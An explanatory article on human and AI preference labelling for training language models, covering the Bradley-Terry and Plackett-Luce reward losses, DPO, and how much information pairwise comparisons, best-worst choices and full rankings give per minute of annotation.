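# Pairwise and ranked human preference labelling: what comparisons reveal and how to tell which features earned the choice

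## What annotators compare and what is learned from it

Preference labelling is a way of collecting training data for language models. An annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt, called *candidate outputs*, and picks the best one or ranks them from best to worst. A judgement of which of two outputs is better is a *pairwise comparison*. Developers gather tens of thousands of judgements, sometimes a million, and use them to train a model to produce the kind of response annotators chose. Preference labelling supplies the human feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train ChatGPT, which was released in 2022. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear.

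A single choice between two outputs gives at most one bit of information. How much a developer learns therefore depends heavily on what question the annotator is asked, how many outputs they see, and which ones. The choice is also hard to interpret, because two outputs usually differ in accuracy, length, tone and formatting at once, and the developer cannot tell from the choice alone which difference decided it.

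### From a prompt to a stored label

In an invented example, a user asks, "Can antibiotics cure the flu?" The developer runs this prompt twice through the language model it wants to improve. The model picks each word partly at random, so the two outputs differ. Output A explains in three friendly paragraphs that a virus causes flu, that antibiotics act on bacteria, and that most people recover with rest. Output B reads, in full, "Yes. Ask your doctor for amoxicillin." An annotator sees the two side by side, with written instructions on what counts as better, and picks A.

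The developer then stores very little about each judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) stored two short video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and a label for the clip the person preferred. For a language model, the record is the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. Some labelling interfaces also collect notes or ratings, but the standard training loss uses only the choice.

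### From labels to scores

To learn from a pile of such records, developers need a rule that connects choices to some underlying quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output a score $r$ and assumes that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

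Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the annotator prefers A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

The scores come from a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and one output and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a copy of a language model, with a small extra layer at the end that produces the number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

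$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted chance. A pair that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes the model, while a pair it orders wrongly changes it a lot. An annotator's slip on an easy pair therefore also has a large effect, because it looks like a pair the model has ordered wrongly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which capped the predicted chance of any choice at 95%, however large the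 gap.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict a 73% preference, and so do scores of 103 and 102, or −4 and −5. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. The labels therefore don't show whether a score of 3 is good, or whether a 3 on the flu question is better than a 1 on a request for a poem. Developers set the level by convention. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero.

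Because a comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, picking the less harmful of two bad answers leaves the same kind of record as picking the better of two excellent ones. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

### From scores to a changed model

The original RLHF recipe then uses the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes outputs to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards outputs unlike any that annotators judged, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

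Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. They start from the known result that if a language model is optimal for a given reward and penalty, the reward can be written in terms of the model's own probabilities.

$$r(x, y) = \beta \left[\, \log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

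In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The troublesome term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible output, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss that needs only the pair and the two models:

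$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Each step then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with a larger effect from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching a score gap of 1 on the flu question means multiplying A's probability relative to B's by about 22,000. This requires only a small change per token (a word or piece of a word), because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If A has 300 tokens and B's probability stays the same, each token in A becomes only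 about 3% more likely on average.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among later models that used DPO or a variant.

### Which difference earned the choice

Suppose an annotator prefers output A, which is correct, long and warm, to output B, which is wrong, short and blunt. The annotator may have picked A because it was correct, because its length made it look thorough, because its tone was kind, or for some mixture of these reasons. The stored label is the same in every case. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out which *features* (properties on which the outputs differ) led to the choice.

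Training goes ahead without resolving this ambiguity. A reward model can fit this pair by scoring accurate medical claims higher, or equally well by scoring length or friendliness higher. DPO raises the probability of output A as a whole, including its reassuring phrases. Only other pairs can separate the explanations, such as one in which the short, blunt answer is correct. If such pairs are rare in the data, the ambiguity remains. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert adds influences outside the text, such as the annotator's culture and the labelling interface, which also end up in the same single number.

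The length of what annotators compare also affects what the reward model learns. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and they settled on clips of one to two seconds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off for agents in simulated environments, where judging a whole run makes credit assignment harder than judging short segments of it. By that standard, credit assignment is hard in the usual language-model comparison, since one choice covers two complete answers, each perhaps several hundred words long.

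### How comparisons became standard

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) proposed that psychologists could use comparisons to measure both physical qualities and qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of specimens in an educational scale. His law relates the distance between two things on a psychological scale to the probability that an observer tells them apart correctly. In a 1928 follow-up, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that the law applies ideally when one observer judges every pair several hundred times. Preference datasets for language models typically hold only one judgement of each pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across thousands of different prompts.

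In 1928, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo documented the formula that reward models use today, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Elo ratings in chess use a closely related idea, in which the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to a probability of winning. Bradley's review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main areas of application.

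Christiano and colleagues brought the method into modern machine learning. Contractors compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds over each pair. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because they observed, while running the study, that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. Their controlled test covered a narrower question, whether a network learns better from error-free comparisons or error-free scores. Comparisons worked clearly better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there, and neither worked consistently better on Atari.

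The format then changed several times as researchers applied it to text. In a 2019 OpenAI project, annotators chose the best of four completions, while the summarisation work that followed used pairwise comparisons (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, so each ranking yielded many pairs. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Annotators preferred the largest resulting model to GPT-3, which was the same size but lacked this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of that gain came from training on human-written demonstrations, so these results do not isolate what the rankings added.

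Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also list the assumptions that this line of work inherited, including that any preference can be measured and put on a scale. A minority of economists reject this assumption, arguing that people have preferences about their own preferences. The success of RLHF shows that the assumption is useful, but not that it is true.

### Human and AI labels today

In many pipelines, the annotator is now a language model. This began in 2022 with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model reads two outputs and a written principle, then picks the output that better fits the principle. Training then works the same way as with human labels. Anthropic still uses the method for its Claude models, with an updated set of principles.

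Price explains much of the spread. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of an AI label at under one cent. The AI figure is a rough guide because it is based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on about a million preference pairs. At those prices, labelling that many would cost at least $1 million with human annotators and less than $10,000 with a model.

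AI labels are used most in open and academic projects, many of which use no human data, and in evaluation, where developers need judgements more often and faster than people can supply them. In some domains, neither a person nor a model has to judge the outputs. For a maths problem, a correct solution can serve as the chosen output and an incorrect one as the rejected output. Similarly, a few lines of code can check whether a response followed an instruction to use only lower-case letters. For open-ended prompts, developers increasingly have a language model grade outputs against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

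People still do the comparing in several places. Companies buy human comparisons from specialist vendors, and Lambert puts a typical contract at around half a million dollars. NVIDIA has trained recent Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences and AI feedback, and its HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human preference data that a developer has released. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and image generators learn from which of several pictures a user selects. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, also sells comparison tests to companies. In 2026, about eight months after it began selling them, its revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year. Research on combining human and AI feedback suggests sending the hardest items to people and most of the others to a model.

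The exact mix of human and AI labels behind the leading commercial models is not public. Lambert reports that the industry regards human data as a substantial competitive advantage, and expects projects that start with AI labels to add human ones as they grow. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. No measurement supports this rule, and human annotators have systematic biases too. Still, the distinction between noise and bias matters for credit assignment. More labels will average out random noise, but if a judge, human or AI, reliably favours longer answers, more labels from that judge only make the preference for length look better established.

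## Choosing between a pair, a best-of-several choice and a full ranking

A developer with four candidate outputs for one prompt can ask an annotator to compare two of them, pick the best of the four, pick the best and the worst, or rank all four. The longer tasks give more information per prompt but take more time, so the options should be compared by information per minute. Counting the pairs that a ranking implies overstates how much information it holds. A ranking of nine outputs, the largest that InstructGPT's annotators produced, implies 36 pairs but holds about as much information as 12 separate pairwise labels.

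### Four formats without mistakes

Suppose first that the four outputs have a definite order, that the annotator always reports it correctly, and that the developer has no idea beforehand what it is. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. An answer gives one bit of information each time it halves this number. Picking the best output leaves 6 orders, so it halves the number twice and gives 2 bits.

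| Format | Orders still possible | Bits | Pairs settled, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Pick the best and the worst | 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Rank all four | 1 | 4.6 | 6 |

Picking the best of four outputs settles three pairs but yields only 2 bits, because the three results overlap. Once A has beaten B and C, it is probably a strong output, and the chance that it also beats D has risen from 50% to 75%. Learning that it beats D therefore adds less than one bit.

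### What mistakes cost

Real annotators sometimes pick the worse output. If a pairwise label is right with probability $p$, and either output was equally likely to be the better one, the label carries

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A label that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19. A developer therefore needs about three pairs labelled at 75% accuracy to learn as much as from one pair labelled at 90%. (Two annotators who err independently, each with 75% accuracy, would agree on only 62.5% of pairs.)

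Bits measure how much a developer learns about which output is better. A reward model also has to estimate how much better it is, and the relevant measure for that is *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely a label lets one estimate an unknown quantity. With many labels, doubling the Fisher information halves the variance of the best possible estimate.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, one pairwise label has Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the gap between two scores, where $p$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the first output. This is 0.25 for two equally good outputs, 0.19 if annotators prefer one of them 75% of the time, and 0.09 at 90%. Labels on a lopsided pair easily establish which output is preferred but give a poor estimate of the gap, since annotators would pick the same winner nearly every time whether the gap was 3 points or 5.

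### Why ranking four outputs is not worth six labels

With more than two outputs, Fisher information is a matrix with a row and a column for each output's score. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, gives a single total. For one choice among $n$ outputs with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the trace is $1 - \sum p_i^2$. If all the outputs are equally good, every probability is $1/n$ and the trace is $1 - 1/n$, or 1/2 for a pair.

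The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of such choices. The annotator picks the best of $K$ outputs, then the best of the remaining $K-1$, and goes on until only one is left. Each choice adds its own information:

$$\sum_{n=2}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$$

$H_K$ is the $K$-th harmonic number. For four outputs, the three choices contribute 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, a total of 1.92. A single pair contributes 1/2, so ranking four outputs is worth 3.8 independent pairwise labels spread evenly over the same outputs. Ranking nine is worth 12.3. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) derives the same factor, per item ranked, as part of a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimate.

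A ranking of four outputs implies six pairs, but these are less informative than six separate labels because their errors are correlated. In the Plackett-Luce model, the annotator forms one noisy impression of each output and sorts the impressions. An annotator who misreads output D and overrates it may place it above A, B and C, which makes three pairs wrong. If the developer collects six separate labels instead, annotators judge D afresh in three of them, so the errors may cancel out.

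If an annotator has a full ranking of four outputs in mind but reports only the best and the worst, the same method gives a trace of 1.79, or 93% of the full ranking's.

| Format | Trace | Worth in pairwise labels | Worth per output read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Pick the best of four | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Pick the best and the worst of four | 1.79 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
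| Rank four | 1.92 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| Rank nine | 6.17 | 12.3 | 1.37 |

The last column matters most for long outputs, where reading takes up much of the annotator's time. Ranking four outputs yields almost twice as much information per output read as comparing pairs. For equally good outputs, however, this advantage cannot exceed a factor of four, no matter how many the annotator ranks.

In a simulation with 1,024 items, Hajek and colleagues generated complete rankings and split them into rankings of smaller and smaller sets, keeping the total number of items read the same. The squared error with pairs was about four times that with full rankings when all items were equally good, and about six times when the true scores ranged from −2 to 2. Rankings may therefore have a somewhat larger advantage when quality varies. One likely reason is that in many random pairs one item is then much better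 than the other, so the choice gives little information about how much better it is.

All these figures measure how well a developer can score the outputs to one prompt. A reward model also has to work on prompts outside its training data, and four pairs from four different prompts may help more with this than 3.8 labels' worth of information about one prompt.

### Picking only the best

Picking the best of four outputs gives less information per output read than comparing pairs. An annotator who reads four outputs could label two separate pairs, but a single pick among the four is worth only 1.5 pairwise labels. Showing more outputs adds little. The trace for $K$ outputs is $1 - 1/K$, which is $1/2$ for a pair and never reaches 1, so a single pick is always worth less than two pairwise labels.

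This limit comes from the shape of the noise that the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assume. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) derives how the value of a single pick grows with the size of the set under other kinds of noise. With bell-curve noise, the gains from larger sets still diminish quickly. The gains are much larger with uniform noise, which is spread evenly over a fixed range. By the paper's formulas, one best-of-four choice under uniform noise is worth 2.7 pairwise choices, and one best-of-nine choice is worth 11.4. Because the noise is bounded, an unusually favourable impression cannot make a weak output win, so winning against eight others is strong evidence of quality. Simulations with ten items and 100 choices showed both patterns.

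Annotators' impressions of long responses probably don't have such a sharp cut-off, since people sometimes misread an answer badly. In any case, a developer who trains with the standard loss has already adopted the assumption under which the limit of two pairs holds. Picking the best still makes sense when it takes no extra work. For example, someone who asks an image generator for four pictures and keeps one has already looked at all four.

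### How long reading takes

Annotators spent only a few seconds comparing a pair of robot or Atari clips, but comparing two long texts can take a hundred times as long. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, for a plain choice between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose to only 455 seconds, probably because they already spent most of the seven minutes carefully reading and weighing the responses.

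News summaries fall between these extremes. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021), workers judged four summaries of each of five articles in about 20 minutes, or about a minute per summary, including the time spent on the articles.

The time needed to judge additional outputs also depends on the prompt. An annotator reads a news article once, whether two summaries follow it or four, so adding a third and fourth summary takes less time than reading the article and the first two. For a one-line question, four answers take about twice as long to read as two.

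### Whether the lower ranks are noisier

The Fisher calculation assumes that annotators make their last choice as reliably as their first, which economists have doubted since the 1980s. In consumer surveys, people rank several products, and researchers use the rankings to estimate how much each attribute, such as price, matters to them. If the ranking model is right, the estimates should be about the same whether researchers use only first choices or the whole ranking. But according to *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014), Hausman and Ruud (1987) observed in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* that the estimates often shrink towards zero as researchers add each lower rank. This would happen if people became less certain further down the list, and most researchers blamed the mental effort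 of ranking many things.

Yan and Yoo show that the same pattern can appear when nobody is tired or careless. They calculated what the standard model would estimate for imaginary respondents who rank three options with perfect consistency, but whose noise follows a bell curve instead of the distribution the model assumes. When the model uses only first choices, it places the top two options 2.33 and 1.30 points above the third. When it uses full rankings, those gaps shrink to 1.97 and 0.95 points, drops of 15% and 27%. Nair, Bhat and colleagues used simulations and two sets of survey data in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, and also trace the apparent unreliability of lower ranks to the wrong noise model rather than to mental effort.

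The survey evidence therefore doesn't establish that ranking tires people, but it suggests that, whichever explanation is right, a model that treats every rank as equally reliable will tend to underestimate the gaps between options.

The choice of format depends heavily on the size of any fatigue effect. If the noise doubles after the first pick, the information in each later pick falls to a quarter. The trace for four outputs is then 3/4 plus a quarter of (2/3 + 1/2), or 1.04, and the ranking is worth 2.1 pairwise labels instead of 3.8. Splitting the four outputs into two separate pairs would give 2.0 labels for the same amount of reading. A developer can test for fatigue by giving the same outputs to some annotators as pairs and to others as part of a ranking. If annotators agree less often about a given pair when it is part of a ranking, the ranking task is adding noise.

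### Best-worst scaling

*Best-worst scaling* asks labellers to pick only the best and worst outputs, usually from a set of four. They don't have to choose between the middle outputs, which is often the hardest choice. The marketing scholar Jordan Louviere developed the format around 1991.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods by having crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". For the rating scale, 20 workers scored each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the researchers put the terms into 6,414 random sets of four, with each term in eight sets, and ten workers picked the most positive and most negative term in each set. A term's score was the percentage of times workers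 picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each method used about 64,000 annotations.

Nobody knows the true sentiment of a word, so the researchers measured how consistently each method reproduced its own results. They split the annotations at random into two halves, ranked all the terms from each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling needed three annotations per term in each half to reach 0.95, while the rating scale needed ten.

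The gap between the correlations was small for single words (0.98 against 0.96) and much larger for phrases that combine a negation with a positive meaning, such as "not hurt" (0.79 against 0.17). People apparently find it hard to place such phrases on a scale, but can still say whether they are more positive than three other terms.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted annotations but did not measure the time or mental effort each task took. Picking two terms out of four takes longer than rating one. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. If that ratio held for sentiment terms, three best-worst annotations would take as long as 13.5 ratings, so they would save no time over ten ratings. The estimate comes from a different task, so it shows only that the advantage of best-worst scaling per minute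 is uncertain.

Han and colleagues used best-worst scaling to sort product reviews and found it too expensive for large collections. They also compared an interface where workers ticked the best and worst of four reviews in two columns with one where workers dragged all four into position on a vertical bar. Ticking gave less scattered results, which fits the idea that placing every item precisely is harder than naming the extremes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because workers using the bar also had to show how far apart the reviews were.

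### From sentiment terms to long responses

The experiment probably favoured best-worst scaling because it used sentiment terms rather than chatbot responses. A worker reads four terms in a few seconds, and most sets of four contain a clear best and worst because the terms range from very negative to very positive on a single dimension. Four responses from one model to one prompt may be nearly equal in quality, and one may be more accurate while another is clearer. Each term was also compared with different terms across eight sets, whereas a response can only be compared with other responses to the same prompt. The experiment compared best-worst scaling with ratings, so it provides no evidence that picking the best and worst of four works better than comparing pairs.

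Studies of summaries come closer to the labelling of model outputs, although they too use ratings as the alternative. Tang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles. The summaries came from four models and covered two collections of 100 news articles each. To measure reliability, the researchers correlated the models' scores from two independent groups of annotations. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the correlation was 0.88 for best-worst scaling and 0.46 for a five-point scale. On the second collection, XSum, the figures were 0.90 and 0.93, so best-worst scaling had no advantage there. All these figures are rough because each correlation is based on only four models.

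Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the summaries varied in quality. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, most ratings were 4 or 5, and forcing people to choose revealed small differences that didn't show up in the ratings. The XSum summaries varied more, and ratings could separate them as well as forced choices could.

Full rankings also gave mixed results. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 people rank five summaries of each article, four from models and one written by a human, while another 60 rated them on a seven-point scale. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For coherence, ranking produced more agreement than rating (0.43 against 0.22) and reached stable results in less working time, but for repetition it produced less agreement (0.18 against 0.27).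 Most summaries contained no repetition and the interface didn't allow ties, so people had to invent an order, and some complained that the summaries were hard to rank.

Forced choices helped with similar summaries in one study and hurt in the other. This may be because the CNN and Daily Mail summaries in Tang and colleagues' study differed slightly in accuracy, while many summaries in the repetition task did not differ at all. The format also matters, because best-worst scaling, unlike a full ranking, lets annotators leave the middle items unordered.

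For AI annotators, reading time hardly matters, so the choice of format depends mostly on accuracy. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, now an old model, judge the intensity of emotions in tweets. Scores from its best-worst choices correlated 0.78 with human scores, against 0.77 for pairwise comparisons and at most 0.66 for ratings. In this study, comparisons matched human scores clearly better than ratings did, but the number of items in each comparison made little difference.

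### When more than two outputs pay

Showing more outputs at once is worthwhile if the longer task takes less time than the pairwise labels it replaces. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of outputs, but the number of decisions needed for a full ranking grows faster. Given four outputs, an annotator who compares two at a time needs three comparisons to find the best and four to find both the best and the worst. Sorting all four can take five comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19.

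The table below combines these counts with the Fisher information. The first column of results uses the seven-minute pair from the study of long responses, assuming three minutes to read each response and one minute for each comparison. The second assumes that reading takes no time, as with single words or small pictures, and that each comparison takes five seconds.

| Format | Long responses: pairwise labels' worth per hour | Items read at a glance: pairwise labels' worth per hour |
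|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair | 8.6 | 720 |
| Pick the best of four | 6.0 | 360 |
| Pick the best and the worst of four | 13.4 | 645 |
| Rank four | 13.5 | 552 |
| Rank nine | 16.1 | 468 |

With long responses, ranking four outputs yields over 50% more information per hour than comparing pairs, and picking the best and the worst yields almost as much as ranking all four. With items that take no time to read, comparing pairs yields more than either. Ranking nine long responses appears to yield the most, but it takes 46 minutes and that yield depends on the annotator staying equally careful through eight successive picks. If fatigue doubles the noise after the first pick, the yield from ranking four drops from 13.5 to 7.4 labels' worth per hour, which is less than pairs provide.

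A developer can replace these assumed times with measured ones by timing a small batch in each format. Ranking $K$ outputs gives more information per minute than comparing pairs if it takes less than $2(K - H_K)$ times as long as comparing one pair. That limit is 2.3 for three outputs, 3.8 for four, 5.4 for five and 12.3 for nine. The limit is 3.6 for picking the best and worst of four, and 1.5 for picking only the best. If a test shows that later picks are noisier, the limits for ranking are lower. For four outputs, doubling the noise lowers the limit to 2.1.

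## Turning rankings into a reward model

To train a reward model on rankings, a developer needs a loss function. The Plackett-Luce model gives a loss for the whole ranking. The developer can also split each ranking into pairs and use the ordinary pairwise loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If annotators behave as Plackett-Luce assumes, the choice matters little. With four equally good outputs, for example, splitting loses about 6% of the information. The choice matters more when annotators have different tastes, because the two losses can then lead to different scores for the same outputs.

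### The probability of a whole ranking

Suppose a reward model gives outputs A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and an annotator ranks them in that order. Under Plackett-Luce, the annotator first picks A from all three outputs, with probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} = 0.665$$

and then picks B from the two that remain, with probability $e^1 / (e^1 + e^0) = 0.731$. C is left over. The probability of the whole ranking is the product, 0.486. For a ranking of $K$ outputs with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, listed from best to worst, the general formula is

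$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.72 in the example. Minimising it raises the score of each pick relative to the other outputs still available at that point. With two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The same ranking implies that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Bradley-Terry gives these results probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731. Adding up the three pairwise losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.471. That is close to 0.486, but the two methods disagree on some rankings in the table.

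| Ranking | Plackett-Luce probability | Product of the three pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| All six | 100% | 87% |

Cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, account for the missing 13%. They can occur when the three pairs are labelled separately, but not in a ranking. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, A must rank above C, yet the pairwise loss counts that third result as new evidence. Pairs that share an output also tend to be mislabelled together, because one misreading of that output can affect them all.

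Statisticians call this splitting *rank breaking*. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) also applies it to single picks, so choosing A from three outputs becomes "A beats B" and "A beats C". These pairs are not independent, but rank breaking can still recover the right scores because, under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing one output over another don't depend on what else the annotator sees. In the example, A comes first 66.5% of the time and B 24.5%. The ratio, 2.7 to 1, is the same when annotators compare only A and B.

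### What happened when InstructGPT's pairs were shuffled

Ouyang and colleagues found that the dependence caused the reward model to overfit, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. This happened in a single pass when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, as if each were a separate label. In a ranking of nine, each output appears in eight pairs, so one pass can use the same text for eight separate updates. Training for several passes also caused overfitting, and this repetition within a pass had the same effect.

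They stopped the reward model from overfitting by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch (the set of examples that a model processes before each update). The network scores each output once, those scores are used in all the pairs, and the prompt contributes to one update. The reward model also predicted held-out comparisons much better. The method saves computation, because nine outputs need only nine runs of the network, however many pairs they form. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs.

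This changed how often the network was updated on the same text, but the loss still treats the pairs as independent. If every pair also counts equally, a ranking of nine outputs has six times the influence of a ranking of four, because it yields 36 pairs instead of six. Lambert describes the usual remedy of averaging the loss over the pairs from each prompt, so that prompts with more outputs don't dominate. But this gives both rankings the same influence, although the ranking of nine is worth about three times as many independent labels. The Plackett-Luce loss needs no such adjustment, because a longer ranking contributes more choices.

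### How much information splitting loses

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses both methods under two main assumptions: annotators' rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly, and the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and output. These features could be the values a pretrained language model computes just before its final layer. Training then only has to learn the weights, whereas InstructGPT's developers could adjust the whole network.

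Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true weights as the number of rankings grows, provided the data cover the relevant features. With enough data, the whole-ranking method also has the smaller variance, but they didn't prove that it has an advantage on small datasets. Their upper bound on its error gets worse as rankings get longer, while their bound for split pairs does not. They attribute this to a loose proof rather than a weakness in the method.

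Their variance formula also shows how large the advantage is. For $K$ equally good outputs, it implies that the pairs split from one ranking are worth

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2} \times \frac{3}{K+1}$$

independent pairwise labels. For four outputs this is 3.6, compared with 3.8 for the whole ranking, a loss of 6%. For nine outputs it is 10.8 compared with 12.3, a loss of about 12%. The loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items, Zhu and colleagues likewise found that the whole-ranking method had smaller errors and that its lead was larger with nine.

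Error bars are a bigger problem, because calculating them as if the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine items were independent underestimates the variance by a factor of 3.3.

### Tests of whole-ranking training

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the two losses on simulated robot tasks. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images by the robot arm's progress in opening a drawer, closing a door or pressing a button. The researchers trained reward models on the rankings, used those models to train the robot, and measured how often it succeeded.

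Splitting rankings into pairs gave a higher average success rate than Plackett-Luce in six of nine comparisons, which covered three tasks and three ranking lengths. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was on the button-pressing task with rankings of five, where Plackett-Luce succeeded 26% of the time and split pairs 7%. Each average came from five training runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the experiment could not have detected the expected efficiency gain of about 4% to 8% for rankings this short. Rankings also did not clearly outperform the same number of single-pair queries, even though each ranking holds more information.

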